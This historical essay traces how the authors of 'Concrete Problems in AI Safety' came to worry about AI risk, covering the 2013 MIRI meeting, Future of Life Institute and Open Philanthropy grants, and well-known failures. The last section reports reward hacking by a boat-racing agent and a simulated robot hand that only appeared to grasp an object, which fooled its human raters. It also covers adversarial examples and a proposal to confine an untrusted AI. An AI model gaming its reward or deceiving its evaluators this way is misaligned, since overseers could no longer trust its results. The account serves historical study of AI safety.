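Amodei had met Yudkowsky nearly three years before that interview. On 27 October 2013 he and Steinhardt joined Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, to question Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) described the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Amodei was still a postdoc in biophysics. In August 2016 he said he had worked in AI for "a couple of years", so he met Yudkowsky before he took a job building speech recognisers.

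He already knew about the subject before the meeting. In the edited transcript MIRI released, Karnofsky opens by saying that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad they thought MIRI's strategy was.

Amodei asked why safety had to start at the lowest level of a system. He said nobody knew exactly what went on inside an image classifier, but he doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous, since the AI could learn the classifier's limitations. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine that Google had built a visual system as good as the human brain's. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a system inside a Friendly AI, as long as it only learned facts and didn't choose actions. He was a little nervous about programs that learned how to act, and much more worried about what present-day algorithms would do on a computer the size of the moon.

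Steinhardt argued that statistical methods could be very robust, and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee to do what it actually promised. If someone draws from a barrel 1,000 times without a failure, and every draw is independent, he would accept that the next draw has less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives almost exactly that:

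(0 failures + 1) / (1000 draws + 2) = 1/1002

The formula is useless if somebody swaps the barrel. Yudkowsky thought a machine that behaves well in 10,000 simulations is drawing from a new barrel when it acts in the real world, and from another if it becomes superintelligent.

He called this the problem of context changes. It is the same idea as distributional shift, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems," so two of the six authors heard a version of that problem from Yudkowsky himself. They could also have learned about it elsewhere, because statisticians had written about it long before and Steinhardt was studying machine learning.

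However, when Yudkowsky brought up his best-known example, an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces, Amodei and Steinhardt said that this class of failure seemed implausible. They also thought it wouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions, while Yudkowsky expected its workings to be opaque to people at first.

This makes it hard to credit Amodei's concern to rationalist writing alone. He had heard the argument about wrong objectives from its best-known advocate and hadn't accepted it. Afterwards, *Superintelligence* was published and he worked at Baidu and Google. By 2016 he was co-writing a paper about machines that satisfy an objective as written but defeat its purpose, and in 2017 he told Wiblin that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity.

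Amodei had spent a lot of time discussing with Karnofsky and Steinhardt what advanced AI might do before he worked on speech, so that work can't have introduced him to the subject. It probably wouldn't have led him to write about AI safety without those conversations, because anyone who built speech recognisers could see that they failed on accents, and few of those people went on to write about it.

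The 2013 meeting also helps explain the paper's form. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Amodei and Steinhardt also thought a description in plain English would be enough for academics, who learn to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone else.

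"Concrete Problems" was a good test of this, because it mostly describes problems in English and leaves others to solve them. Amodei told Baum that the AI community had reacted extremely positively. Even Oren Etzioni, by then a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI, had called the authors "the right people asking the right questions". Yudkowsky could have replied that he had been talking about Friendly AI, and that approval of a paper on cleaning robots didn't show that academics would work on superintelligence.

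### Steinhardt's essay of June 2015

In January 2014, Steinhardt returned to the question of how to reach academics. According to a summary that MIRI (2014) published, he told Muehlhauser that he would motivate AI safety by pointing to the bad results of poorly engineered systems and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. The task would then be to avoid "unacceptable software errors". Muehlhauser said he had once drafted an article along those lines, but that some people weren't excited about the framing. Steinhardt was describing what might persuade other researchers, which may not be what had persuaded him.

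In June 2015, Steinhardt addressed those researchers himself in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He asked whether AI should be built with as much care as a bridge, and whether it also needs precautions beyond ordinary good engineering.

He answered yes to the first question, even for the AI of 2015. He thought machine learning researchers wrote excellent software, but he was worried about the statistical models it produced. A model might have hundreds of thousands of parameters, so it was hard to tell how it reached a prediction. Engineers couldn't divide it into parts and fix one without affecting the others. It could also break when the data changed. He cited a program for picking out names in text that was 92 per cent accurate on one set of documents but 58 per cent accurate on another that looked similar. There was little practical theory to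 predict when a model trained in one situation would work in another.

On the second question, his answer was a tentative yes for the long term. He counted only risks that could affect a large part of the world's population, and he listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, systems too opaque for people to intervene in, and powerful machines with goals that are too narrow. He considered each of these unlikely but not implausible. The total could still be large. If there were five independent risks of 2 per cent each, for example, the chance that at least one of them would happen is

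1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10 per cent, before counting any that nobody has thought of yet.

Steinhardt had changed his mind about one of the risks, the one from narrow goals. In 2013 he had called Yudkowsky's version of it implausible. Now he granted that it "may seem implausible at face value" but argued that it should be taken seriously because machine learning makes it easy for an AI to acquire knowledge and hard for it to acquire values.

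A learning system learns about the world from data, but a programmer almost always writes its goal by hand. Experience also corrects the system's false beliefs but not its bad goals. If a delivery robot believes that a shut door is open, it will bump into the door and find out. But if its goal is to deliver parcels fast, whatever state they arrive in, it will throw them over the fence and score well every time, so nothing it observes will count as a mistake.

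The robot could learn from its owner's complaints, but Steinhardt argued that these corrections would contain systematic errors, because people are often wrong about what they value, sometimes act immorally, and change their values over time. This is a good reason to think that values are harder to learn than facts, but it doesn't show that a small error would end in catastrophe. He supported that claim with other considerations, such as his expectation that an AI would run much faster than a human brain and might gain abilities too quickly for the usual trial and error.

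Steinhardt acknowledged that others had reached similar conclusions. He disagreed with the strongest form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis but said his own argument would often lead to the same conclusions. He cited Omohundro, as well as Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and thanked seven people for comments on a draft, among them Christiano, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Nate Soares of MIRI. He had also heard the conclusion from Yudkowsky at least 20 months earlier and rejected it. When he later accepted it, he gave a reason based on how people build learning systems.

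Steinhardt was franker about catastrophe in this essay than he and his co-authors were in "Concrete Problems" a year later, although both were written for other researchers. He published the essay under his own name, while three of the paper's six authors were from Google, which announced the paper on its research blog. Readers who took the paper as a full account of its authors' fears would have underestimated Steinhardt's, at least.

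In *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) again tried to connect the failures of present systems with the ones people fear from future systems. In *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, he says he cares about the subject because AI may automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades, but he doesn't say when or how he came to believe this.

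### Christiano's route from LessWrong

Christiano was the first of the six to express concern in writing. In December 2010, while studying mathematics at MIT, he posted "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI" on LessWrong. He suggested running an untrusted AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The AI's keepers would see only the output they chose to decrypt. He was already using Yudkowsky's vocabulary, and he assumed that such an AI could be dangerous enough to need confining.

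Christiano then worked on mathematical logic with MIRI. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that Christiano was developing a probabilistic version of metamathematics that had come out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012. Yudkowsky was one of his co-authors on this work.

The problem goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define its own notion of truth, because it would then contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. They looked for a system P that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P itself, and that obeys the rule

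if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The system can therefore determine its own probabilities to any finite precision, though not exactly. Consider a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G. If P(G) were above 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore probability 0 to G. Only P(G) = 0.5 avoids a contradiction.

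MIRI wanted results like this because an AI that rewrites its own code has to reason about its own reasoning. Steinhardt told the meeting that he didn't think AI researchers generally recognised such self-reference as an important problem. Certainly nobody would run into it by training a neural network.

Over the next two years Christiano moved closer to machine learning in a series of essays on his blog, AI Control. Steinhardt cited three of them in 2015. In one of the three, "The Steering Problem", Christiano asked whether someone with access to all the abilities of a human-level machine could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. "Concrete Problems" draws on another of his informal essays in its discussion of scalable oversight. Amodei told Wiblin that Christiano was probably one of the people who had done most to promote clear thinking about safety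 and to connect it to current AI.

Christiano's concern can't have started with direct experience. He was a theorist who had been writing about dangerous AI for more than five years before the paper, and his best-known experiments with neural networks, in which people taught a simulated robot by comparing video clips, date from 2017. He might have become concerned without LessWrong, since Good and others had published similar warnings. But in 2010 he was an undergraduate with an idea for imprisoning a superintelligence, and there were few other places where readers would take it seriously.

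### Olah, Schulman and Mané

Olah has no university degree. He became known for blog posts and diagrams that explain how neural networks work. He, Amodei and others started the AI company Anthropic in 2021. In a conversation among its co-founders, a speaker who is evidently Olah recalls that he was 19 when he met Amodei, on his first visit to the San Francisco area. They later sat next to each other at Google Brain. He could have learned about AI risk from Amodei at either point, but he doesn't say in the conversation that he did.

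Olah's first dated statement on the subject is the post that launched "Concrete Problems". In it he complained that most earlier discussion had been speculative, so he must have known something of that discussion. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, he described how networks with different designs and training data develop the same internal features and circuits, which he found remarkable. Years of trying to see inside neural networks could easily have made him concerned about how little people understand them, or he may have chosen this research because he was already concerned.

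Schulman knew more about reinforcement learning than any of the others. He had helped develop trust region policy optimization, a widely used method that keeps a learning agent from changing its behaviour too much in a single step. He and Steinhardt later contributed to another list of research problems, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which presented four: making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering what systems do, and reducing the hazards of deploying them. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment. His interest has clearly lasted, but none of this shows when it began.

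Mané worked at Google on TensorBoard, a tool that shows engineers what is happening while a network trains. The main evidence of Mané's concern is the paper and Amodei's remark to Wiblin that the six "had all thought a little bit about this problem" before they decided to write together.

Having co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is weak evidence that a researcher feared a catastrophe from AI. Amodei and colleagues wrote that AI was likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial and presented the paper's problems as practical ones, so an engineer could have joined them just to make software more reliable.

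Amodei said in 2016 that the six authors had found they shared the same general perspective. Amodei and Steinhardt had been discussing MIRI with Karnofsky since at least 2013, Christiano had been working with MIRI at the time, and Olah had known Amodei for years, so the six cannot be assumed to have reached it independently.

### How the audience affects the story

Amodei told nearly the same story in both interviews, but in a different order. In 2016 he started with speech recognition and came to Bostrom and Yudkowsky later. In 2017 he started with the AI safety community. He had known its work for a while but hadn't been happy with its abstract talk of utility functions and incentives, which he didn't think anyone could act on. He talked about speech recognition after that. One reason for the different order is that Baum had asked how he became interested in safety, while Wiblin had asked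 why he wrote the paper.

The listeners were different too. Conn introduced the 2016 interview by describing a series of White House meetings where many researchers had insisted on discussing only short-term problems. Baum (2016) wrote that October that many people in AI had reacted poorly to the talk of superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it at worst "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Conn and Baum weren't hostile to long-term concerns, but Amodei was promoting the paper to people who were, so it made sense to start with a failure that every engineer would recognise.

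Wiblin worked for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, and many of his listeners wanted to work on AI safety. Amodei was more open with this audience about the possibility of extinction and about his disagreements with MIRI. He didn't accept that catastrophe was the default outcome, or that avoiding it required solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. He thought there might be a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as it got closer. He thought working on safety now was like installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue.

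Amodei told Wiblin that he had chosen his vocabulary deliberately. Many machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about malevolent machines attacking their creators, he said, and "we shouldn't go around with every other word we say being AGI". The blogger jefftk spoke to him the same month and came away with a similar message, that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017).

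Amodei didn't mention his meeting with Yudkowsky in either interview when he explained how the paper came about. He probably wasn't hiding it, since MIRI had published its summary of the meeting with all the participants' approval. Anyone explaining several years in two minutes will leave things out, and an afternoon with Yudkowsky would have been easy to omit in 2016.

Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a profile for general readers, wrote that Amodei "found direction in a personal tragedy". A tragedy can't explain why he came to think that a machine might pursue the wrong objective, though it may well have given direction to his career as a whole.

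The record of the 2013 meeting is free of hindsight, which makes it the best evidence of Amodei and Steinhardt's views. But they had come to criticise MIRI, and the published summary is a list of disagreements, so it probably makes their views look further from Yudkowsky's than they were. If they had thought the whole subject was nonsense, they wouldn't have spent so much time on MIRI's strategy.

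| Author | Earliest dated sign of concern | Known contact with rationalists or their writing | Experience with learning systems by June 2016 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2013, meeting with MIRI | Read Yudkowsky and Bostrom; argued with Yudkowsky in person | About two years, mainly on speech recognition | Good on the order of events, weaker on causes |
| Steinhardt | October 2013, meeting with MIRI | Argued with Yudkowsky in person; cited him in 2015 | Doctoral research in machine learning | Good, with a visible change of mind by 2015 |
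| Christiano | December 2010, LessWrong post | Wrote for LessWrong; worked with MIRI | Mostly theoretical | Strong that rationalist contact came first |
| Olah | June 2016, the paper and his post | Through Amodei and other co-authors; his own reading is unclear | Visualising and explaining neural networks | Weak on how it began |
| Schulman | June 2016, the paper | Through co-authors; his own reading is unclear | Designing reinforcement learning methods | Weak on how it began, good on later interest |
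| Mané | June 2016, the paper | Through co-authors; Mané's own reading is unclear | Software for monitoring the training of networks | Very weak |

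## Conferences, grants and advisers from 2014 to 2017

Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt were all involved in the same grant programme a year before "Concrete Problems" came out. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Krakovna and Tegmark had helped to found in 2014, announced grants to Christiano and to a summer programme for which Steinhardt had sought funding. Amodei sat on the panel that reviewed the applications.

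Records of grants and meetings include dates and amounts, so they are good evidence of who met whom and who paid, but weaker evidence of what anyone believed. A grant or a conference might persuade someone who wasn't worried before, let someone who was already worried spend working hours on the problem, or make the subject respectable enough for colleagues to take up. All of these help a field grow, but only persuasion explains how a researcher first became concerned.

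### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to its *AI conference* (2015), the organisers kept the media out and promised that nobody would share a speaker's words without permission.

The guests included Russell, DeepMind's three founders, Orseau, and Richard Sutton, one of the main developers of reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky came with four colleagues from MIRI and Bostrom with six from FHI, together making up 12 of the 77 people on the guest list. Christiano and Steinhardt also attended, as did Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's future founders.

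Amodei, Olah, Hinton and Bengio are not on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants, two more than the list names, so it is unlikely that all four attended.

The people who brought the two groups together had ties to the rationalists. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, paid for the whole conference and also gave money to MIRI and FHI. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists one of its researchers as an organiser and author of the technical agenda. János Kramár, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute in 2010 and had run two MIRI workshops in Boston.

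Russell's group and the Singularity Institute had evidently met in Berkeley before they met at the San Juan conference. Nick Hay, whom Legg had mentioned in 2008 as a student associated with the institute, was by then one of Russell's doctoral students. It isn't clear when Hay joined Russell, so his link to both groups doesn't show how Russell first came across the institute's arguments.

The best evidence that the conference changed minds comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker run by Holden Karnofsky that began as a project of GiveWell. Howie Lempel, a member of its staff, attended, and Open Philanthropy later wrote that the conference drew prominent people who had shown no previous interest in AI safety, many of whom seemed to take the issue more seriously afterwards. It didn't name them, and it was explaining why it had given the organisers another $100,000. The conference's rule against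 repeating what people said makes the claim very hard to check. The people it described can't include Russell, Legg, Christiano or Steinhardt, who had all expressed their concern earlier.

### The open letter

Russell drafted an open letter that came out of the conference, and was the first to sign it. Quanta Magazine quotes its main request, for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and the sentence "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." By the end of 2015 the letter had more than 8,600 signatures. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the signatories included DeepMind's founders and the heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

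A signature is weak evidence that the signer worried about catastrophe, because an engineer who thought superintelligence was centuries away, or impossible, could agree with both sentences that Quanta quoted. The mild wording probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, and those signatures made the subject respectable.

Musk committed $10 million and cited the letter's signatories as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He had already spoken publicly about the risks of advanced AI, and from the letter he learned of a research field he could fund.

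According to Open Philanthropy, the letter was also part of the reason an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who then pressed for the foundation to use similar language in a call for research proposals. But some mainstream AI researchers still dismissed the concerns, Russell said in the summary of a 2015 lecture, which Krakovna (2015) reproduced in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*.

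### The 37 grants

About 300 research groups applied for Musk's money, requesting a total of $105 million. The institute picked 37 winners. The total awarded was $7.1 million according to the institute's annual report and $6.5 million according to its current website, but the individual awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830.

The largest award by far was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a centre to study AI strategy. MIRI received two grants totalling $299,310. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that grew out of the rationalist community, received $111,757, and its summer programme, the one Steinhardt applied for, received $88,050. These five awards came to just under $2 million, or 30 per cent of the total, and the four smaller ones made up 7 per cent.

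Most of the other recipients were university researchers. Russell received $342,727 for work on aligning machines' values with people's. Daniel Weld, who had asked in 1994 how to keep software agents from doing harm, received $200,000 for research on ethical constraints in programs that make plans.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises the research that the money funded. Christiano asked for $50,000 to study systems that act as a human operator would have told them to if the operator had been involved. Such a system might be nearly as safe as one under constant supervision and take up less of people's time, but it has to predict the operator's instructions correctly. Owain Evans, at Oxford, planned to infer people's preferences from their choices while allowing for procrastination and impulsiveness, which would relax the assumption in inverse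 reinforcement learning that people act rationally. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the main American AI association, wanted a machine to detect when it was in a situation its designers hadn't anticipated. It would rule out unsafe actions before it tried to maximise anything, and request help from people.

Open Philanthropy, which had added $1,186,000 to Musk's donation, reviewed the results after about a year and a half. It judged that nine projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme, and that four others were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety and then carry on as before, in which case a grant leads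 to no new concern or research.

The grants were too small to tempt many professors to claim a belief they didn't hold. Several of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

### Advisers to a donor

Karnofsky already knew Amodei and Steinhardt when Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015. By about May, Amodei was one of its technical advisers. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how he and Lempel read the first-round applications to the Future of Life Institute. Amodei argued for advancing 11 proposals. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that the ten would have been eliminated without him.

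So Amodei was helping a donor decide which safety research to pay for a year before he published any himself in "Concrete Problems".

It is less clear when the other two, Steinhardt and Christiano, became advisers. Open Philanthropy called Steinhardt an adviser in its review of the grants, which it wrote around the start of 2017, and called Christiano one in March 2017. GiveWell said that at least one of Open Philanthropy's paid advisers was among the applicants in 2015, but didn't name the person.

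These researchers mostly influenced Open Philanthropy, which relied on them as advisers to tell it which laboratories mattered and whose research plans made sense. All three were concerned about advanced AI before they advised it, so the role can't have been the source of their concern, though it did give them a say in other people's careers.

### Berkeley, OpenAI and Montreal

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It chose Russell because, as it explained in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), it considered him more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. Russell already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust and smaller sums from the Future of Life Institute and the US military's research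 agency, but he didn't plan to open a centre without much more funding. The grant also drew in Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, two of the 2015 grantees, as collaborators.

The OpenAI grant of March 2017 was much larger, at $30 million over three years, and had a different purpose. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and another member would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected the benefits to come mainly from its partnership with OpenAI, and hoped that a leading laboratory's involvement would make work on safety more legitimate and a better career.

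OpenAI had described its mission as building safe AI since its founding in 2015, so the grant didn't introduce its leaders to the subject. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, said there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant.

Bengio is the main example of a researcher who may have become concerned about advanced AI after a conference. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $2.4 million over four years for safety research at his Montreal institute, including $1.6 million for his own group and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* had found Bengio "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier, and thought the Future of Life Institute's January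 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, had changed his mind. CSER (2017) described that conference as a sequel to Puerto Rico. Another commenter partly credited Bengio's student David Krueger, who ran AI safety meetups at the institute and later co-wrote the 2018 reward modeling paper with Leike.

Both comments are hearsay, and Bengio didn't start warning the public about advanced AI until 2023. In 2017 he may have been interested in safety as a research problem rather than afraid. He probably didn't do it for the money. His group received $400,000 a year, which was all he thought it could use productively on safety, and Google had given him and seven colleagues $3.37 million, according to VentureBeat's *Google forms Montreal AI research group*.

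| Recipient | First recorded concern | Money or post | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Question about control in 1994; convinced by 2013 | $342,727 in 2015; $5,555,550 in 2016 | More research and more collaborators |
| Christiano | December 2010 | $50,000 in 2015; adviser by March 2017 | Paid time for ideas he already had |
| Steinhardt | October 2013 | $88,050 for a summer programme in 2015; adviser by about early 2017 | Influence on students and on a donor |
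| Amodei | October 2013 | Adviser by about May 2015 | Influence on which projects won grants |
| OpenAI | Founding mission, 2015 | $30 million in 2017 | A board seat for the donor; respectability for safety work |
| Bengio | 2017, by hearsay | $1.6 million for his group in 2017 | Safety research in a leading laboratory |

### Whether donors set the agenda

Critics of this philanthropy argue that a few rich donors and their friends decided what counted as AI safety. A small social circle did advise on, receive and hand out much of the money. In 2017 Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. MIRI's former director, Luke Muehlhauser, had gone to work for GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. To their credit, Open Philanthropy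 and GiveWell disclosed these ties themselves.

The terms of the grants gave the donors some control too. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) let Bengio choose his projects, but warned that the funder would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of it on directions it didn't find promising. Donors can also influence a field unintentionally. The Future of Life Institute told its 2015 finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell suspected that this discouraged some strong applicants and partly explained why the winning projects included so little deep learning, the technology behind most of the recent progress.

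The usual reply is that the donors funded people who were already worried, and the dates support this for everyone in the table except perhaps Bengio. This is a good answer to the suggestion that researchers became concerned because they were paid to, but it doesn't address the complaint about the agenda. Donors who choose among worried researchers also choose which worries get students, workshops and published papers. Those choices affect any history of the subject, because researchers who found funding left behind more papers and interviews than those who had other worries and didn't find funding.

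Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley, OpenAI and Montreal almost nine times as much in total as it gave MIRI, which pursued the rationalists' own research programme. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's approach, and then $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

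## Failures that researchers saw in their own systems

In December 2016, Amodei and a colleague published one of the best-known failures of a learning system, a racing boat that went round in circles. The boat can only have confirmed Amodei's concern about AI or made it more specific, because he had argued with Yudkowsky about the dangers three years earlier and had been advising a donor on AI safety for about a year and a half. Comparing dates can also show whether researchers in the other famous cases were worried before they saw the failures.

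### A circuit that became a radio

The earliest of these cases doesn't seem to have worried the people who reported it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) described attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Layzell wanted it to oscillate 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but he gave his program only ten transistors and a board of switches for connecting them. The program wired up circuits, measured them and recombined the best.

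When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the program got nowhere, because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. Above 60 cycles a second, the score was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 measurements, and k is a constant. A strong, steady signal near the target frequency scores well wherever it comes from.

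Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some high-scoring circuits instead amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Those waves stayed steady for the two milliseconds of each test. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but once the program set up the circuit again, they worked with the iron on or off. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was connected.

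Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio, which they called only the second device ever to construct its own sensors. They compared this to the way evolution turned jaw bones into ear bones. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) treated evolved circuits as a puzzle for engineers, who often couldn't work out how the circuits operated. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues cited the radio as an example of reward hacking. They interpreted the same result using a theory about wrong objectives.

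### Images that fool a network

In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it go wrong. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for a change r that minimises

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for small changes to an image that make a network give it a chosen wrong label. The search minimizes the sum of two terms. One is a loss that is low when the network gives the altered image the chosen label, and the other is the size of the change, multiplied by a constant that sets how much size counts. The researchers succeeded with every image they tried. Changes too small to notice led AlexNet, a leading image classifier, to label a whole set of pictures as ostriches. Researchers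 call such altered images adversarial examples.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than tailored changes do. On handwritten digits, tailored changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Much heavier random noise left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

We can see why in a classifier that adds up weighted pixels, as the checkers programs added up weighted features. Suppose it has 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If we shift every pixel by 0.06 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.06, or about 4.7. If we shift the pixels in random directions instead, their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about √784 × 0.1 × 0.06, or 0.17.

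The changes also worked on networks they weren't designed for, so the errors weren't just accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of digits, designed changes to fool one of them, and enlarged the changes slightly. The other network then got 43 per cent of the digits wrong, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size.

Szegedy and colleagues discussed this as a puzzle about how networks generalise and did not mention catastrophe. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues suggested that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts". That is a serious criticism of the technology, but a classifier that mistakes a bus for an ostrich is not pursuing a goal.

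The connection with reward hacking came later, in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a neural network might one day judge how well an agent was doing. An agent searching for high scores could then find inputs that the network wrongly rates highly. Researchers are still trying to explain the underlying flaw, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

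Of the early cases, the 2013 paper on adversarial examples is the most likely to have caused concern about advanced AI. Ilya Sutskever co-authored it two years before he helped found OpenAI with the mission of building safe AI. But the order of events is weak evidence, since many people who studied adversarial examples never went on to warn about advanced AI.

### The boat and the robot hand

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the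 agent scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributed the boat's behavior to a fault in reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to its goal to make learning easier. If the course takes 100 seconds and has 40 targets, and a loop of the lagoon takes 5 seconds and hits three, the boat can hit 60 targets by circling in the time it would take to finish the course.

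One way to avoid this is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every position s a value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 1, a boat that returns to its starting point earns nothing overall, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

"Concrete Problems", which OpenAI recommended for a longer discussion of the issue, came out six months before the boat example, so the boat can't have prompted it. Other failures might have, since the paper already mentioned agents that won video games by exploiting glitches. But it also described research on reward hacking as predominantly theoretical, and called for experiments that could induce the problem. The boat later provided a good example that nobody had staged. The speech recognisers that failed on accents are a more likely influence on Amodei.

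Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that a system trained on human feedback had also failed. Christiano and his co-authors had trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using human comparisons of video clips as they had for the backflip. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

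The robot could do this without any notion of deception, because its training pushed it toward behaviour that people would approve of, and people couldn't judge depth from a flat picture. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a guide to distance. The failure was a small, harmless case of the scalable oversight problem, which Christiano had been writing about for years.

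| Failure | Date of report | First recorded concern among those involved | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | 2002 | None known | An example for later writers |
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | Sutskever, through OpenAI's mission, 2015 | Possible cause, but no direct evidence |
| Boat race | December 2016 | Amodei, October 2013 | Confirmation |
| Simulated hand | June 2017 | Legg, 2008; Christiano, 2010; Amodei, 2013 | Confirmation |

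In November 2017 Leike and colleagues published grid worlds they had designed to bring out failures of this kind. They wrote that the agents' failure on some of the problems was "to be expected", because the agents had no mechanism for dealing with them. Such an experiment is useful for testing a remedy, but its results are unlikely to have alarmed the people who designed it.

### Krakovna's list

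By 2018 several people were collecting such cases, and Krakovna (2018) combined their lists in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She called the cases "specification gaming", a term that covers both reward hacking by learning agents and similar tricks in simulated evolution. The list started with about 30 examples, and readers later sent in about 20 more. She had helped found the Future of Life Institute four years earlier, so her concern led to the list rather than resulting from it.

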